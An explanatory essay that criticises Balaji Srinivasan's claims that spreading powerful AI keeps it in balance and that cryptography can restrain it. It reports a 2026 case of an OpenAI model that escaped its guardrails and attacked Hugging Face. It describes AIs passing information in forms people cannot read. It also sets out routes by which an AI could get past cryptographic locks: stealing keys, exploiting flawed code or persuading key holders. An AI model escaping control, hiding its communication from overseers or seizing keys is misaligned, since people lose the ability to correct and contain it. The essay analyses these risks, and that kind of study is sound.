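# Criticisms of Balaji Srinivasan's views on AI and decentralization

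## What Srinivasan argues about AI, cryptography and the state

Balaji Srinivasan is an American-born Singaporean investor and writer who argues that powerful AI will end up in many hands, and that this is good. He co-founded the genetic-testing company Counsyl, was a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and later became chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. In 2022 he published *The Network State*, a book on how to start a new country from the internet, and he later founded the Network School, a retreat for entrepreneurs and technologists.

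Most of his case on AI is in two places. One is a two-hour conversation with the podcaster Nathan Labenz, Cognitive Revolution's *Balaji Srinivasan on Polytheistic AI, Human-AI Symbiosis, and Prospects for AI Control*, in which Srinivasan took care to date his remarks to 11 December 2023 because the field moves so fast. The other is a short essay on his own website, *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic*. It carries no date, but it links to a16z's *Balaji Srinivasan* (2025), a podcast episode that came out on 28 July 2025, and it dates from that summer. Between them they make four claims:

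1. There are many AGIs, not one, so power will balance. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work.)
2. AI is amplified intelligence, which people must prompt and check.
3. "Crypto can constrain AI", because AI is probabilistic and cryptography is deterministic.
4. Governments want control of AI, not safety.

### Many AIs, each with people attached

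Srinivasan uses "polytheistic AI" to mean a world of many strong AI systems, built by different groups, with none dominant. He contrasts this with "monotheistic AI", in which one all-powerful AI decides the future. In the 2025 essay, he argues that the polytheistic picture fits what he observes, since many factions have models, the models have converged on similar abilities, and the best has no huge lead. He therefore expects a balance of power among combinations of people and AI, rather than a single machine that turns everyone into paperclips, as in the thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make them. He adds that AI is decentralizing for now because there are so many AI companies, small teams can do so much more with the right tools, and good open-source models keep coming.

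In 2023 his reasons for expecting many AIs were looser and more cultural. He told Labenz that flight evolved separately in birds, bats and bees, so intelligence may also arise in several ways. He thought the paperclip story drew heavily on the Bible, with its vengeful God and pillar of salt, and that people raised with many gods would more naturally expect many AIs. His political reason was that China has secured its own version of each important American technology, including social media and electric cars, and will want its own AI too. That would make at least two AI powers, and he expected India to add more. He thought each civilization might eventually fund its own AI and consult it as an oracle, while engineers maintained it behind the scenes like temple priests.

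This leads him to welcome proliferation, the spread of powerful AI to many holders, including people who would misuse it. When Labenz remarked that a cheap technique for joining two models showed how hard proliferation would be to contain, Srinivasan answered that this was "really good". He argues that if everybody has a powerful AI, nobody has an advantage. He also offered a conjecture about open weights, the trained parameters of a model released for anyone to download, run and alter. Anyone who holds the weights can use them to search for an input that makes the model fail, just as an altered picture of a giraffe can make an image classifier report a dog. If such a search always succeeds, he reasoned, every open model has a kind of off switch, and "open weights means safety".

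Srinivasan's second claim is that AI is "amplified intelligence", meaning that it extends the person who directs it and does not act independently. According to the essay, today's AI works "middle-to-middle": a person has to set the task and check the result, and business spending moves to those two steps as AI speeds up the work between them. A more capable user therefore gets more capable AI. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, he traced the idea back to fire and stone axes, borrowing the anthropologist Richard Wrangham's thesis that cooking moved part of digestion outside the body and freed energy for a larger brain. On this view, people have been half machine for a very long time. When Labenz imagined an AI as able as Elon Musk that anyone could copy, Srinivasan saw it as twenty or thirty more people with Musk's reach and had no objection.

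He made the same point to people who fear that AI will kill everyone by asking what the actuator is. An actuator is whatever turns a computer's output into physical action, such as a robot, a drone or a person following instructions. Srinivasan allowed only two kinds of answer.

Srinivasan argued that an AI could act through people under its influence, but that those people would have interests of their own. An AI directing a thousand people would have a thousand principal-agent problems, like an employer trying to get staff to serve the firm and not themselves. If each of *n* people can win or lose, there are 2ⁿ possible outcomes, and everybody wins in only one of them. In most of the others, somebody has a reason to defect. A few fanatics might still obey, and he compared them to a terrorist cell, a threat that states already know how to handle.

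Srinivasan says the AI could also be a drone, which has no interests and will destroy itself on command. In 2023 he thought that enough internet-connected robots for such a scenario might be five, ten or fifteen years away. By 2025 he was writing that killer AI "is already here, and it's called drones", and that people should worry about drones instead of chatbots. Even with enough robots, he argued, an AI could outlast its makers only if the robots dug ore, built data centers and generators, and defended them against attack. Meanwhile Apple, Google and Microsoft could wipe it out by pushing an update to a billion devices. He said Bitcoin is the nearest thing to a program that nobody can turn off, and it survives only because millions of people keep it going.

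Srinivasan expected massive economic disruption, above all for American professions that depend on licenses, such as law and medicine. He saw that as a normal part of history, like the disruption farm and factory workers had already lived through.

### What cryptography is supposed to stop

"Crypto" usually means blockchain currencies and the systems built on them, while cryptography is the wider mathematics of secrecy and proof. Srinivasan moves between the two. He told Labenz that crypto is to cryptography what the internet is to computer science, the main place where people apply the theory.

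In the essay, the third claim is that AI can get past a captcha, the puzzle a website sets to keep bots out, but cannot fake a balance on a blockchain. It can solve some equations, but not cryptographic ones. An AI's output is a likely answer, but a cryptographic check either passes or fails, and being likely does not help an answer pass.

In the interview, Srinivasan wants cryptography to do two things. The first is to prove where something came from. An AI can produce a convincing photograph, but it cannot produce someone else's digital signature without that person's private key, a secret number that lets only its holder sign messages, move funds or command a device locked to it. If people sign what they publish and record it on a blockchain, the result is a history of who asserted what, and when, that would be extremely expensive to falsify. The second is to control machines. He argued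 that by the time there are enough robots to be dangerous, their owners will have locked them with private keys, so no single AI could command them all. He thought crypto had made this practical by giving people a reason to look after their keys. For years, cryptographers had nagged people to keep their keys both secret and within reach, without much success. Then people began using keys to protect the money in their crypto wallets, and now, he said, hundreds of millions of people manage them.

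He named chaos as a second mathematical limit, alongside cryptography. In a chaotic system, a tiny error in the starting measurement grows roughly exponentially, so each further stretch of forecast requires many times more precision. Someone could build systems of this sort that no intelligence could predict far ahead, however long it thought. He qualified the cryptographic half of the argument by saying that "some of this stuff breaks down" if somebody proves that P equals NP (roughly, that every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve).

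*AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic* ends by gathering these arguments into four constraints, and Srinivasan sums up his position as "constrained AI rather than omnipotent AI". The economic constraint is that every call to a model costs money and that many models compete. The mathematical constraint is that AI "provably" cannot solve chaotic, turbulent or cryptographic equations. The practical constraint is that AI needs prompting and verifying, and the physical one is that it still depends on people to sense their surroundings and type in what they find. He concedes that these limits may not last, because someone could unify AI's probabilistic thinking with the strict logic computers have always been good at, which he calls an open research problem. He had also hedged in 2023, when he said that an AI that lived without human help was not "completely impossible", only a long way off.

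### Governments, and the way out of them

Speaking to Labenz about the state, Srinivasan said, "They don't care about AI safety. What they care about is AI control." He was responding to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Srinivasan saw the threshold as a first step towards a "software FDA", an agency that would delay software as he believes the US Food and Drug Administration delays medicines. He objected even though the threshold exempted almost everyone, saying that the first income tax form was also simple and that only the very rich had to worry about it.

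His evidence was the government's record. He argued that fear of nuclear accidents had kept the United States from getting cheap nuclear energy, while it still had nuclear weapons. He also held the American and Chinese governments responsible for the COVID-19 virus, which he said was "credibly alleged" to have come from research they funded, and he thought it absurd to ask the same two governments to guard against engineered pathogens by rationing computing power. He granted that a highly competent government might strike the right balance, but he did not believe the U.S. government was that competent, and he said people who look to it for AI safety have mistaken "GOV" for "GOD". He also did not believe it would stay powerful enough for its rules to matter, because interest on its debt was overtaking its defense budget.

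Srinivasan bases this on a forecast that the world is splitting into three spheres of technology, which he labels NYT (the New York Times), CCP (the Chinese Communist Party) and BTC (Bitcoin).

| Sphere | What Srinivasan expected of it in 2023 |
|---|---|
| American | Strong in software, but weak in the physical world and at risk of regulating its own AI to death |
| Chinese | Highly centralized, with huge clean data sets and the ability to roll out robots at scale |
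| Global | Decentralized, with crypto wealth behind it, open-source AI, and no limits on computing or copyright |

The borders between the spheres are loose. Apple, for example, straddles one because it designs in California and manufactures in China. Srinivasan sympathizes with the global sphere, which he described as a freedom movement and in which he expected Indians and Israelis to be prominent. He calculated that if Bitcoin reached a few hundred thousand dollars, between a third and a half of the world's billionaires would owe their fortunes to crypto, and he expected them not to defer to Washington or Beijing. He wanted India to do for AI what it had done for medicines, when it ignored Western patents and built a generic drug industry. Under his proposal, developers there would train models on any film, song or book they liked, and copyright owners who objected could sue in Indian courts.

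Srinivasan sees the law as a platform underneath technology, and thinks a developer who does not control it can lose everything built on top. "If you're really serious about technology, you need your own sovereignty," he said, adapting a line about software and hardware that Steve Jobs took from the computer scientist Alan Kay. His plan for getting sovereignty is the network state, an online community that buys land in many places and seeks diplomatic recognition as a country. In *The Network State*, a "startup society" first becomes a "network union", an online community that can act collectively. Its members then pool their money to buy property around the world and link the sites online, forming a "network archipelago". If the archipelago is impressive enough, an existing government may recognize it, and only then does it become a network state.

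An earlier essay, also titled *The Network State* (2021), calls the result "a territory one can acquire but not conquer". In the podcast episode *Balaji Srinivasan on The Network State*, Srinivasan and Smith (2022) give the order of work as "cloud first, land last". The strategy is exit, which means leaving a state's authority for another system instead of changing the state from within. This strategy connects with the claim about cryptography because he expects blockchains to supply property and contract law across borders, and to bind AI systems as well as people.

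### The position in 2026, and its critics

a16z's summaries of Srinivasan's 2026 appearances show a change of emphasis but no retreat from any of the four claims. In a16z's *Balaji & Benedict Evans* (2026), from February, he discusses AI's "real capabilities and limits" with a technology analyst. In April his main theme became the need to check AI's work. According to a16z's *Balaji on Why AI Raises the Cost of Verification* (2026), AI makes things cheaper to create and more expensive to verify, pushes companies towards dealing within a "trusted tribe", and makes everyone a CEO. Two weeks later, a16z's *Balaji Srinivasan* (2026) presented cryptography and blockchain data as ways to rebuild trust online, which is the proof-of-origin half of his argument, but did not mention the control of robots.

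The summary of the episode on verification describes physical tasks as easier to automate than digital ones, which appears to be a new claim. In 2023, physical friction was among Srinivasan's chief reasons for calm. The two views may be compatible, since he had already written in 2025 that AI does best where a person can check the result by eye, and anyone can see whether a robot has stacked boxes.

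Critics have attacked three parts of this. AI safety researchers, and people who take their worries seriously, such as Labenz, object that spreading powerful AI ignores the danger of misuse. Many of them argue against open weights in general and never mention Srinivasan. Computer security specialists and writers on AI risk doubt that cryptography restrains a capable AI, which may be able to bypass the encryption or manipulate whoever holds the key. Journalists and academics who follow the politics of Silicon Valley, among them Gil Durán and David Karpf, charge that the anti-state programme serves a wealthy few. They usually name Srinivasan, as do some bloggers. After Srinivasan warned other technology leaders of a 2028 contest that would set "Red and Blue" America against them, Nat Wilson Turner, in the blog post *2028*, called it "a great suggestion".

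## Does giving everyone powerful AI keep it in balance?

Towards the end of the Cognitive Revolution interview, Srinivasan said he welcomed proliferation because "if everybody has 1, then nobody has an advantage on it." By June 2025 he treated this condition as met, writing in the list of thoughts in Marginal Revolution's *Balaji on AI* (2025) that "Decentralized AI is already here." He took that to mean a balance of power.

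The argument needs three things to be true:

1. The AIs stay roughly comparable, so that nobody pulls far ahead.
2. Comparable power protects people, even from holders who want to do harm.
3. Each AI remains an extension of its user, so that a balance among AIs is also a balance among people.

### Will the leading AIs stay close together?

The public models of late 2026 look much as Srinivasan said they would. Several companies have strong models, and the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, trail them by some months.

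That does not make everyone's AI equal. The leading labs have stronger models that they have not released. Someone with a data center is also more powerful than someone running a single copy of the same model. Srinivasan himself made a related point in 2023, when he said that a company with millions of user sessions to learn from, such as the drone maker DJI, would find it much easier to train a model than everybody else.

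*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, doesn't mention Srinivasan but gives reasons to expect many AIs to coexist. Millidge argues that to take over before its rivals caught up, a single AI would have to use each improved version of itself to build the next, doubling its abilities in much less time than its lead over the nearest competitor. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, assumed doublings within seconds or hours. But training a new model now takes three to six months, Millidge says, and expanding chip and power supplies also takes months or years, so a lab with a lead of a few months would complete one or two cycles at most. He also thinks the returns diminish, because developers have to multiply their resources each time they want to cut a model's error by the same amount.

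If one AI did get ahead anyway, Millidge expects the others to ally against it. He compares this to multiplayer strategy games like Civilization, where the strongest player can beat any single opponent but not several at once. The comparison gives a reason to expect balance but not peace, because he says these games usually settle into two almost equally strong alliances that stay at war until the end.

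Millidge calls confident predictions on this question foolhardy. He points out that people who expect one AI to win also expect a close race beforehand, much like the present one. Srinivasan's observation that many factions have similar models is therefore weak evidence about whether one AI will win or several will stay in balance.

Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, doubts that this kind of balance would last, based on his experience of trying to maintain it in practice. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he discusses "polytheistic AI" as the main alternative to a single global AI project, though the passage does not name Srinivasan. He worries that such a world is "an inherently unstable equilibrium". Ethereum runs on many computers that have to agree on a shared record, and if most of them used the same program, one bug could corrupt it. Its community pushed people towards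 alternatives, and the share using the leading program, Prysm, fell from above 70% to under 45%. Buterin says the market did not do this by itself, because people had to notice the problem and coordinate. They were also dealing with software that could not improve itself. He argues that once AIs are more powerful than humans, nobody will be able to restore the balance.

He gave a more mathematical version of the worry to the careers organization 80,000 Hours in 2024. If every AI grows exponentially, the ratios between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. A simple model shows how much depends on this. Take two AIs, one of them 10% more capable, and wait until the one behind has become ten times as capable as it was:

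- If each improves at a rate proportional to its own ability, the lead is still 10%.
- If the rate is proportional to the square of its ability, the leader is now eleven times as capable as its rival.
- If the rate is proportional to the square root, which gives the sort of diminishing returns Millidge expects, the lead has shrunk to about 3%.

Nobody has measured which of these is closest to the truth, and Millidge says there is no direct evidence. Srinivasan's answer to runaway growth was that an AI cannot take off alone without an army of robots. That answer addresses an AI acting by itself, but not a company or government that already has people, factories and soldiers and gets such an AI first.

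Buterin's experience also poses a problem for Srinivasan's politics. If a balance has to be maintained, someone must do what competition authorities do in ordinary markets, but Srinivasan does not trust governments with AI at all. Ethereum relied on social pressure instead, which Buterin says worked "to some extent".

### Does having the same AI make people safer?

Even a stable balance might be dangerous. Labenz made this point to Srinivasan by analogy with gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more infectious or deadly in order to study it. If COVID-19 did leak from a government laboratory, Labenz said, it would be strange to respond by sending a gain-of-function kit to every home in the world and asking all eight billion people to report anything interesting. He thought AI developers were doing something similar by compressing powerful models until they could run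 anywhere.

Srinivasan agreed that one bad option does not make its opposite good, but he did not explain why the home kits would be safe. Instead, he replied that the American and Chinese governments would be terrible guardians, and that other countries were already funding their own AI and would not obey American rules. This may show that nobody can stop proliferation, but Labenz had asked whether proliferation was dangerous.

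Srinivasan had come closer to an answer earlier in the conversation, when he said that the human immune system is "really, really good" at defending against novel viruses, though he allowed that someone could "maybe" make a super virus. That argument is hard to reconcile with his belief that a novel pathogen from a laboratory had just killed millions of people despite their immune systems.

Giving everyone equally powerful AI deters only people who have something to lose and whom others can identify. Hypothetically, if a billion people had the same powerful AI and one in a million wanted to use it for mass harm, there would be 1,000 attackers. Everyone else's AI would deter them only if victims could find out who attacked, and it would protect victims only if defense took about as few resources as attack. If each attacker tried once and defenses stopped 99.9% of attempts, the chance that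 at least one attack succeeded would still be about 63%. To get it below 1%, defenses would have to stop all but one attempt in 100,000.

How much that matters depends on the attack. A bank can absorb one successful theft, but one engineered pandemic could be a catastrophe. Millidge likewise argues that a large enough population of well-behaved AIs can contain a rogue one, much as societies contain criminals, if defense is at least as strong as offense. But if offense is far stronger, he argues, a single rogue AI could do immense damage no matter how many well-behaved ones there are.

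Millidge thinks computer security generally favors defenders, especially if they have AI engineers of their own. But he suspects that a superintelligence would be very good at attacking.

The first half of that gives Srinivasan's view some support. But people with the same AI are not equally able to defend themselves. Buterin wrote in 2023 that security professionals generally regarded the state of computer security as "pretty terrible". A hospital and a criminal gang can download the same model, but the hospital may still lack the staff to fix its old software.

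Srinivasan's other safeguard was his conjecture that anyone with a model's weights can search for an input that makes it fail. The idea has some support. Labenz told him about researchers at FAR AI, a safety research group, who beat a superhuman Go program with a strategy that any good human player would have defeated easily. But Srinivasan himself suspected that engineers could probably make models less vulnerable to such inputs, which would make the safeguard less reliable. Even if they don't, a defender who finds the right input still has to get it into a model running on the attacker's machine, and the attacker may have altered the weights by then. The search is also just as useful to attackers. Labenz noted that access to the weights makes it especially hard to guard a model against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get it to ignore its safety training.

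Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a regular newsletter on AI, argues in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026) that open-weight frontier models are unsafe and that nothing can fix this. He was arguing against open release in general, and in particular against an open letter whose signers included the chip company Nvidia and, later, OpenAI and Google. He says supporters call open models safer for reasons that apply to open-source software but mostly not to weights. Many people can read a program's code and spot a mistake in it, but nobody can do that with the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights.

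Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that nobody can recall an open model. He raises it while discussing the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress that would require large AI providers to be able to shut a model down in a crisis. He supports the bill but points out that open-weight models "cannot have a kill switch". He also argues that no law can deal with catastrophic risks if it lets anyone publish any open model, whatever the government decides.

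The best defense of open release does not depend on Srinivasan's conjecture. Part of that defense is that open models help safety research. Labenz said that even Meta's release of Llama 2, which some safety advocates had opposed, had turned out well for safety because outsiders could use it to study how models work inside. A larger part is that if only a few organizations have the best AI, everyone else has to trust them. Buterin fears that AI could let a political elite of 500 people, or even a board of five, control a whole country and leave opponents no remote place to regroup.

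Many people seem to share this fear of monopoly without wanting everyone to have the technology. In small social media polls that Buterin ran, the majority in all nine cases preferred delaying highly advanced AI by ten years to letting one company, government or international body monopolize it. He wondered whether banning extremely advanced AI research and requiring developers to open whatever remains legal might be more popular than licensing.

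Labenz also thought the level of capability mattered. He said that proliferation had been good so far, but that he was concerned about models so powerful that nobody could predict what would happen if they spread. Srinivasan proposed no capability threshold. The lag between closed and open models softens the disagreement a little, since defenders can see what a new level of capability makes possible some months before anyone can download it. But that only helps if they use the time, and if someone is willing to hold back a model that proves dangerous.

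### Does each AI stay attached to a person?

A balance among AIs protects people only as long as the AIs do what people want. Srinivasan thinks they will, because he sees AI as amplified intelligence. Labenz pointed out that a simple program can give a model a goal and run it in a loop, so that it makes a plan, acts on it, looks at the result and plans again. In 2023 such agents usually got stuck. Labenz thought, correctly, that the design was sound but the models were not yet good enough. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Somebody still chooses the goal, but the agent makes most of the decisions along the way.

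Srinivasan still maintained in 2025 that agents could not set complex goals or properly verify their own output. Even where that remains true, people may not check what an agent produces when they should.

Labenz also doubted that human involvement always helps, citing a Google DeepMind study of difficult medical cases in which the AI alone made better diagnoses than doctors who were using it. Something similar had already happened in chess, where the best player was for a while a human working with a computer, until the human stopped being any help. Srinivasan replied that someone still has to prompt the AI, that smarter users get more out of it, and that nearly free medicine would be a great thing. Labenz agreed about the medicine. But if a smarter user always meant a smarter AI, the doctors in the study should have improved the diagnoses instead of making them worse.

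When Srinivasan asked what would physically kill people, Labenz answered with habitat loss. Humans caused most recent extinctions by using the land for something else, not by hunting. People might be displaced in a similar way if AI systems ran production among themselves and no longer needed human workers. Labenz said only that the chance of this was high enough to take seriously. Srinivasan treated it as a prediction about jobs and compared it to the decline of farming, which employed about 40% of Americans in 1900. But farm workers could move into other work that needed people, and Labenz was worried about a world without such work. Asking what would physically kill people also doesn't address this concern, since habitat loss does not require anyone to attack.

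Competition could make this more likely. Buterin argues that civilizations where humans play a minor role would outperform those where humans insist on control. The rivalry that is supposed to protect people would then also reward them for handing over decisions. Millidge describes the same pressure on AIs, because one that spends some of its resources helping humans will expand more slowly than one that doesn't. Buterin would like AI to amplify people, and he suggests tools that take human feedback at every step and, later, brain-computer interfaces. But he thinks people would have to build this kind of AI on purpose, while *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic* by Srinivasan says that AI already amplifies people today.

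Srinivasan's reply that people are hard to command is stronger but incomplete. He said employees are not like his own hand, which always obeys because it lives or dies with him. But his count of 2ⁿ possible outcomes leaves out how likely each one is, and he gave an example of how to improve the odds. He said OpenAI's staff had been able to act together because they all stood to gain from a company worth $80 billion. An AI with money could also pay people, who would not have to be fanatics and might not know who was paying them.

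The followers might also be other AIs. Labenz described techniques that let models pass information directly to one another in a form people cannot easily read. He said developers could insist that models use ordinary language, but that this would have drawbacks. If AIs started to coordinate this way, it would be hard to keep thinking of each one as a single person's tool, held in check by everyone else's.

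A 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, offers evidence for both sides. The attacker was an OpenAI model that had "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails", in the words of Ted Lieu, one of the two congressmen behind the AI Kill Switch Act. This is evidence against the idea of AI as amplified intelligence. But OpenAI could turn the model off because it controlled it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in Washington that the company had permanently deactivated the model, according to notes that Mowshowitz reprints. Srinivasan's own example of an off switch, an update pushed out by Apple, Google or Microsoft, also depends on centralization, because the world has "just a few operating systems, just a few countries". That is in tension with his hope that everyone will have their own AI. He gave Bitcoin as an example of a program that is very hard to turn off,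 because so many people keep it running. Millions of people could do the same for a popular open model.

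## Can cryptography restrain capable AI?

If nobody can recall an open model once millions of people are running it, the only way to restrain it is to control its access to resources such as money, servers and drones. Srinivasan thinks cryptography can do this. But his argument in *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic* treats three separate claims as one: that AI cannot forge a cryptographic proof, that it cannot break the mathematics behind the proof, and that people can therefore contain it. He is right about the first. The second is uncertain, and even if it is true, the third does not follow.

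### What a digital signature guarantees

A digital signature depends on a pair of numbers: a private key, which the owner keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may see. In RSA, one of the oldest systems, the owner makes the pair from two prime numbers. A toy version works like this:

1. Alice picks the primes 3 and 11 and multiplies them to get 33. She publishes 33, together with the number 3, as her public key.
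2. Her private key is 7. She can work this out because she knows the primes: 3 × 7 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 on division by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20.
3. To sign a message, she first runs it through a standard formula that turns any text into a short number, called a hash. Suppose the hash is 4. She raises it to the power of her private key and keeps the remainder on division by 33. Since 4⁷ is 16,384, her signature is 16.
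4. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the public power, 3. Since 16³ is 4,096, the remainder on division by 33 is 4, which matches the hash.

If someone alters the message so that its hash becomes 5, Alice's signature no longer matches. Signing the new message requires her private key, and the obvious way to get that is to factor 33 into primes. Anyone can factor 33, but real RSA keys usually have 2,048 binary digits, and nobody knows how to factor a number that large on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. Bitcoin relies on a different problem, but there too it is infeasible to compute the private key from the public one, even though the reverse is easy.

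An AI cannot fake a digital signature by imitation. A model could study millions of real signatures and produce a number that looks like one, but the number would fail the check, however close it was to a valid signature. An AI cannot fake a blockchain balance either, because thousands of computers hold copies of the record and reject any payment without a valid signature. It could make a convincing screenshot of a balance, but anyone who checked the blockchain would see that it was fake.

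Srinivasan explains this by saying that AI is probabilistic and crypto is deterministic. That explains why imitation fails, but an AI can also write and run an ordinary program, which is as deterministic as any other. The strict check may even help an AI look for an attack, because it shows at once whether the attack worked. Cryptography Engineering (2026), cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, makes the similar point that when a complete attack runs in a few hours, anyone can confirm it by running the code.

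### Nobody has proved that the problems are hard

Srinivasan writes that AI "provably" cannot solve cryptographic equations, but no such proof exists for the signatures that blockchains and websites use. Their security depends on hardness assumptions, which are beliefs that certain problems would take too much computing to solve. Green explains that this kind of cryptography needs a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse, except for one party who has a "trapdoor". People have found only a handful of suitable problems, and he thinks too few people have studied even RSA for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain.

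Westerbaan (2023) said in *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?*, a discussion on a cryptography mailing list, that cryptographers design their systems "with the hope" that breaking them takes at least a certain amount of effort, and that they had misjudged the effort before. He also gave the best reply on Srinivasan's side, which is that some of the problems these systems rely on may not have a much faster solution, in which case even a future AI would make no difference.

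Srinivasan conceded in 2023 that a proof of P = NP would undo part of his argument. This concedes too little, because a fast way to factor large numbers would break RSA without settling whether P equals NP. Even a proof that P does not equal NP would not be enough for his argument. It would show only that some problems are hard in the worst case, while a signature system needs its particular problem to be hard for almost every key.

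AI made progress on several such problems in 2026. In July, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. Its security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had shown that a certain hidden symmetry would permit an attack, but not whether anyone could find one in HAWK's lattice. One AI worker rejected the idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work. The effort took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, and the person supervising it was not an expert in lattices.

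Anthropic says the attack effectively cut HAWK's key strength in half. Each bit of strength doubles the attacker's work, so halving the number of bits reduces the work by far more than half. For example, using round numbers rather than HAWK's own, an attacker who can try a trillion keys a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try 2¹²⁸ keys, but only about seven months to try 2⁶⁴. For the smallest version of HAWK, which its designers had published as a challenge, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. For the two larger versions, according to The Hacker News (2026), it fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸², which leaves both out of practical reach.

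HAWK's designers could have restored its strength by doubling its key size, but Green points out that efficiency was the whole reason for using it. PostQuantum's *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team used GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK with a different mathematical method. The designers withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic's announcement, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, a September article on the same site.

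That article was mainly about factoring. Since 2020, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored had been 829 bits long. In September 2026, Eric Lu of the company Cognition reached 862 bits with an AI coding agent, and 16 days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 with Claude. The agents adapted existing software to run on graphics chips and used idle machines, but did not discover a new method. Weis said that many organizations with fleets of such chips could now break 1,024-bit keys, which is still far short of 2,048.

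In October, AI overturned a famous hardness assumption, the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1999, holds that every method of solving 3-SAT with *n* variables takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some fixed *c* above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a long list of simple logical conditions can all be true together. OpenAI published a method whose running time grows more slowly than that bound, and Anthropic followed with its own proof (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). A simpler proof followed a month later (Cook, *An elementary refutation of ETH*, 2026).

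This does not threaten anyone's keys directly. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the method amounts to trying every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The method is also too slow to show that P equals NP. Earlier that month OpenAI had released solutions to 372 other open problems, and Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) judged that none of them brought the P versus NP question closer to an answer. But researchers had relied on the exponential time hypothesis for 27 years, and an AI showed that it was false.

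The November results came closer to systems in use. Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards meant to resist quantum computers. Its running time is "quasi-polynomial", meaning it grows much more slowly than an exponential as the problem gets larger. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching the internet company Cloudflare.

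A new panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), examined the algorithm before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the algorithm falls far short of breaking the standards. Even against their weakest versions, it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer, which is much worse than already known attacks. The panel expects the algorithm to improve but does not know whether the improvements will matter in practice. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and some of its other results strengthen the case for lattices with less structure. On December 3, the US standards agency, NIST, said it remained confident in its standards.

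The same week, however, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, a December article in The Record, reported separate, unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use. The discoveries led US officials to urge a faster switch to newer systems, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

None of these cryptographers was writing about Srinivasan, but their findings support a weaker version of his claim, that AI has not publicly broken the main standards and that cryptographers can respond to a new attack with larger keys or different mathematical problems. CIRG recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and building systems that can switch schemes quickly. Switching is harder for a blockchain than for a company, which can push an update to its customers, because a blockchain's users have to agree on the change and then move their own coins to new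 keys. Coins whose owners had lost their keys would stay exposed.

### Chaos limits forecasts, not reactions

Srinivasan brought up chaos to answer the fear that a superintelligence could think for the equivalent of a million years and then make one unbeatable move. It is a good answer to that fear because if a small error in measuring a system doubles every second, it is about a million times larger after 20 seconds, and no amount of thought will recover the missing precision.

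But an AI can act, see what happened and adjust, instead of relying on a single move. In the same example, a controller that measured and corrected the system a hundred times a second would let an error grow by only about 0.7% between corrections. It would need good sensors and strong enough motors, but not a long forecast. Srinivasan told Cognitive Revolution that people would have to "react" to chaotic systems in real time, and a machine can usually react faster than a person. Earlier in the conversation, he described how Boston Dynamics uses feedback control to keep its legged robots moving.

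People defending against an AI cannot forecast a chaotic system either. Many harmful plans, such as stealing a password, don't require forecasting one.

### Getting past a lock without breaking it

Even if the mathematics holds, a valid signature shows only that someone with access to the private key signed the message. It doesn't show that the owner meant to sign it or that the message is true. An AI trying to command a locked drone or empty a crypto wallet can therefore look for a flaw in the software, steal the key or persuade its owner to use it.

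AI is already good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic reports that before the HAWK attack, Claude had found vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that other programs use to encrypt data. The algorithms were sound, but programmers had made mistakes implementing them.

Srinivasan anticipated this. He said that defenders could have an AI attack their own code "to make sure the code is perfect". They can also have it write a computer-checkable formal proof that a program meets its specification. This is probably his best reply, because one proof can rule out a whole class of mistakes. But Green warns that such proofs depend heavily on how people state what they want to prove, and that experts often have to check that statement. A proof that a drone obeys only signed commands would not protect against a thief who has the signing key. Defenders also have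 to install the better code, including on machines already in use.

Stealing a key usually means getting into the computer that holds it, or into one that can request a signature. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute described a test of this kind of skill in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated network for practicing attacks. Both OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest range without help in every run they completed. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had never succeeded.

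The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were fighting back, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The test shows that an attacker can compromise a network without breaking the mathematics of encryption, but not that AI can rob any well-guarded company.

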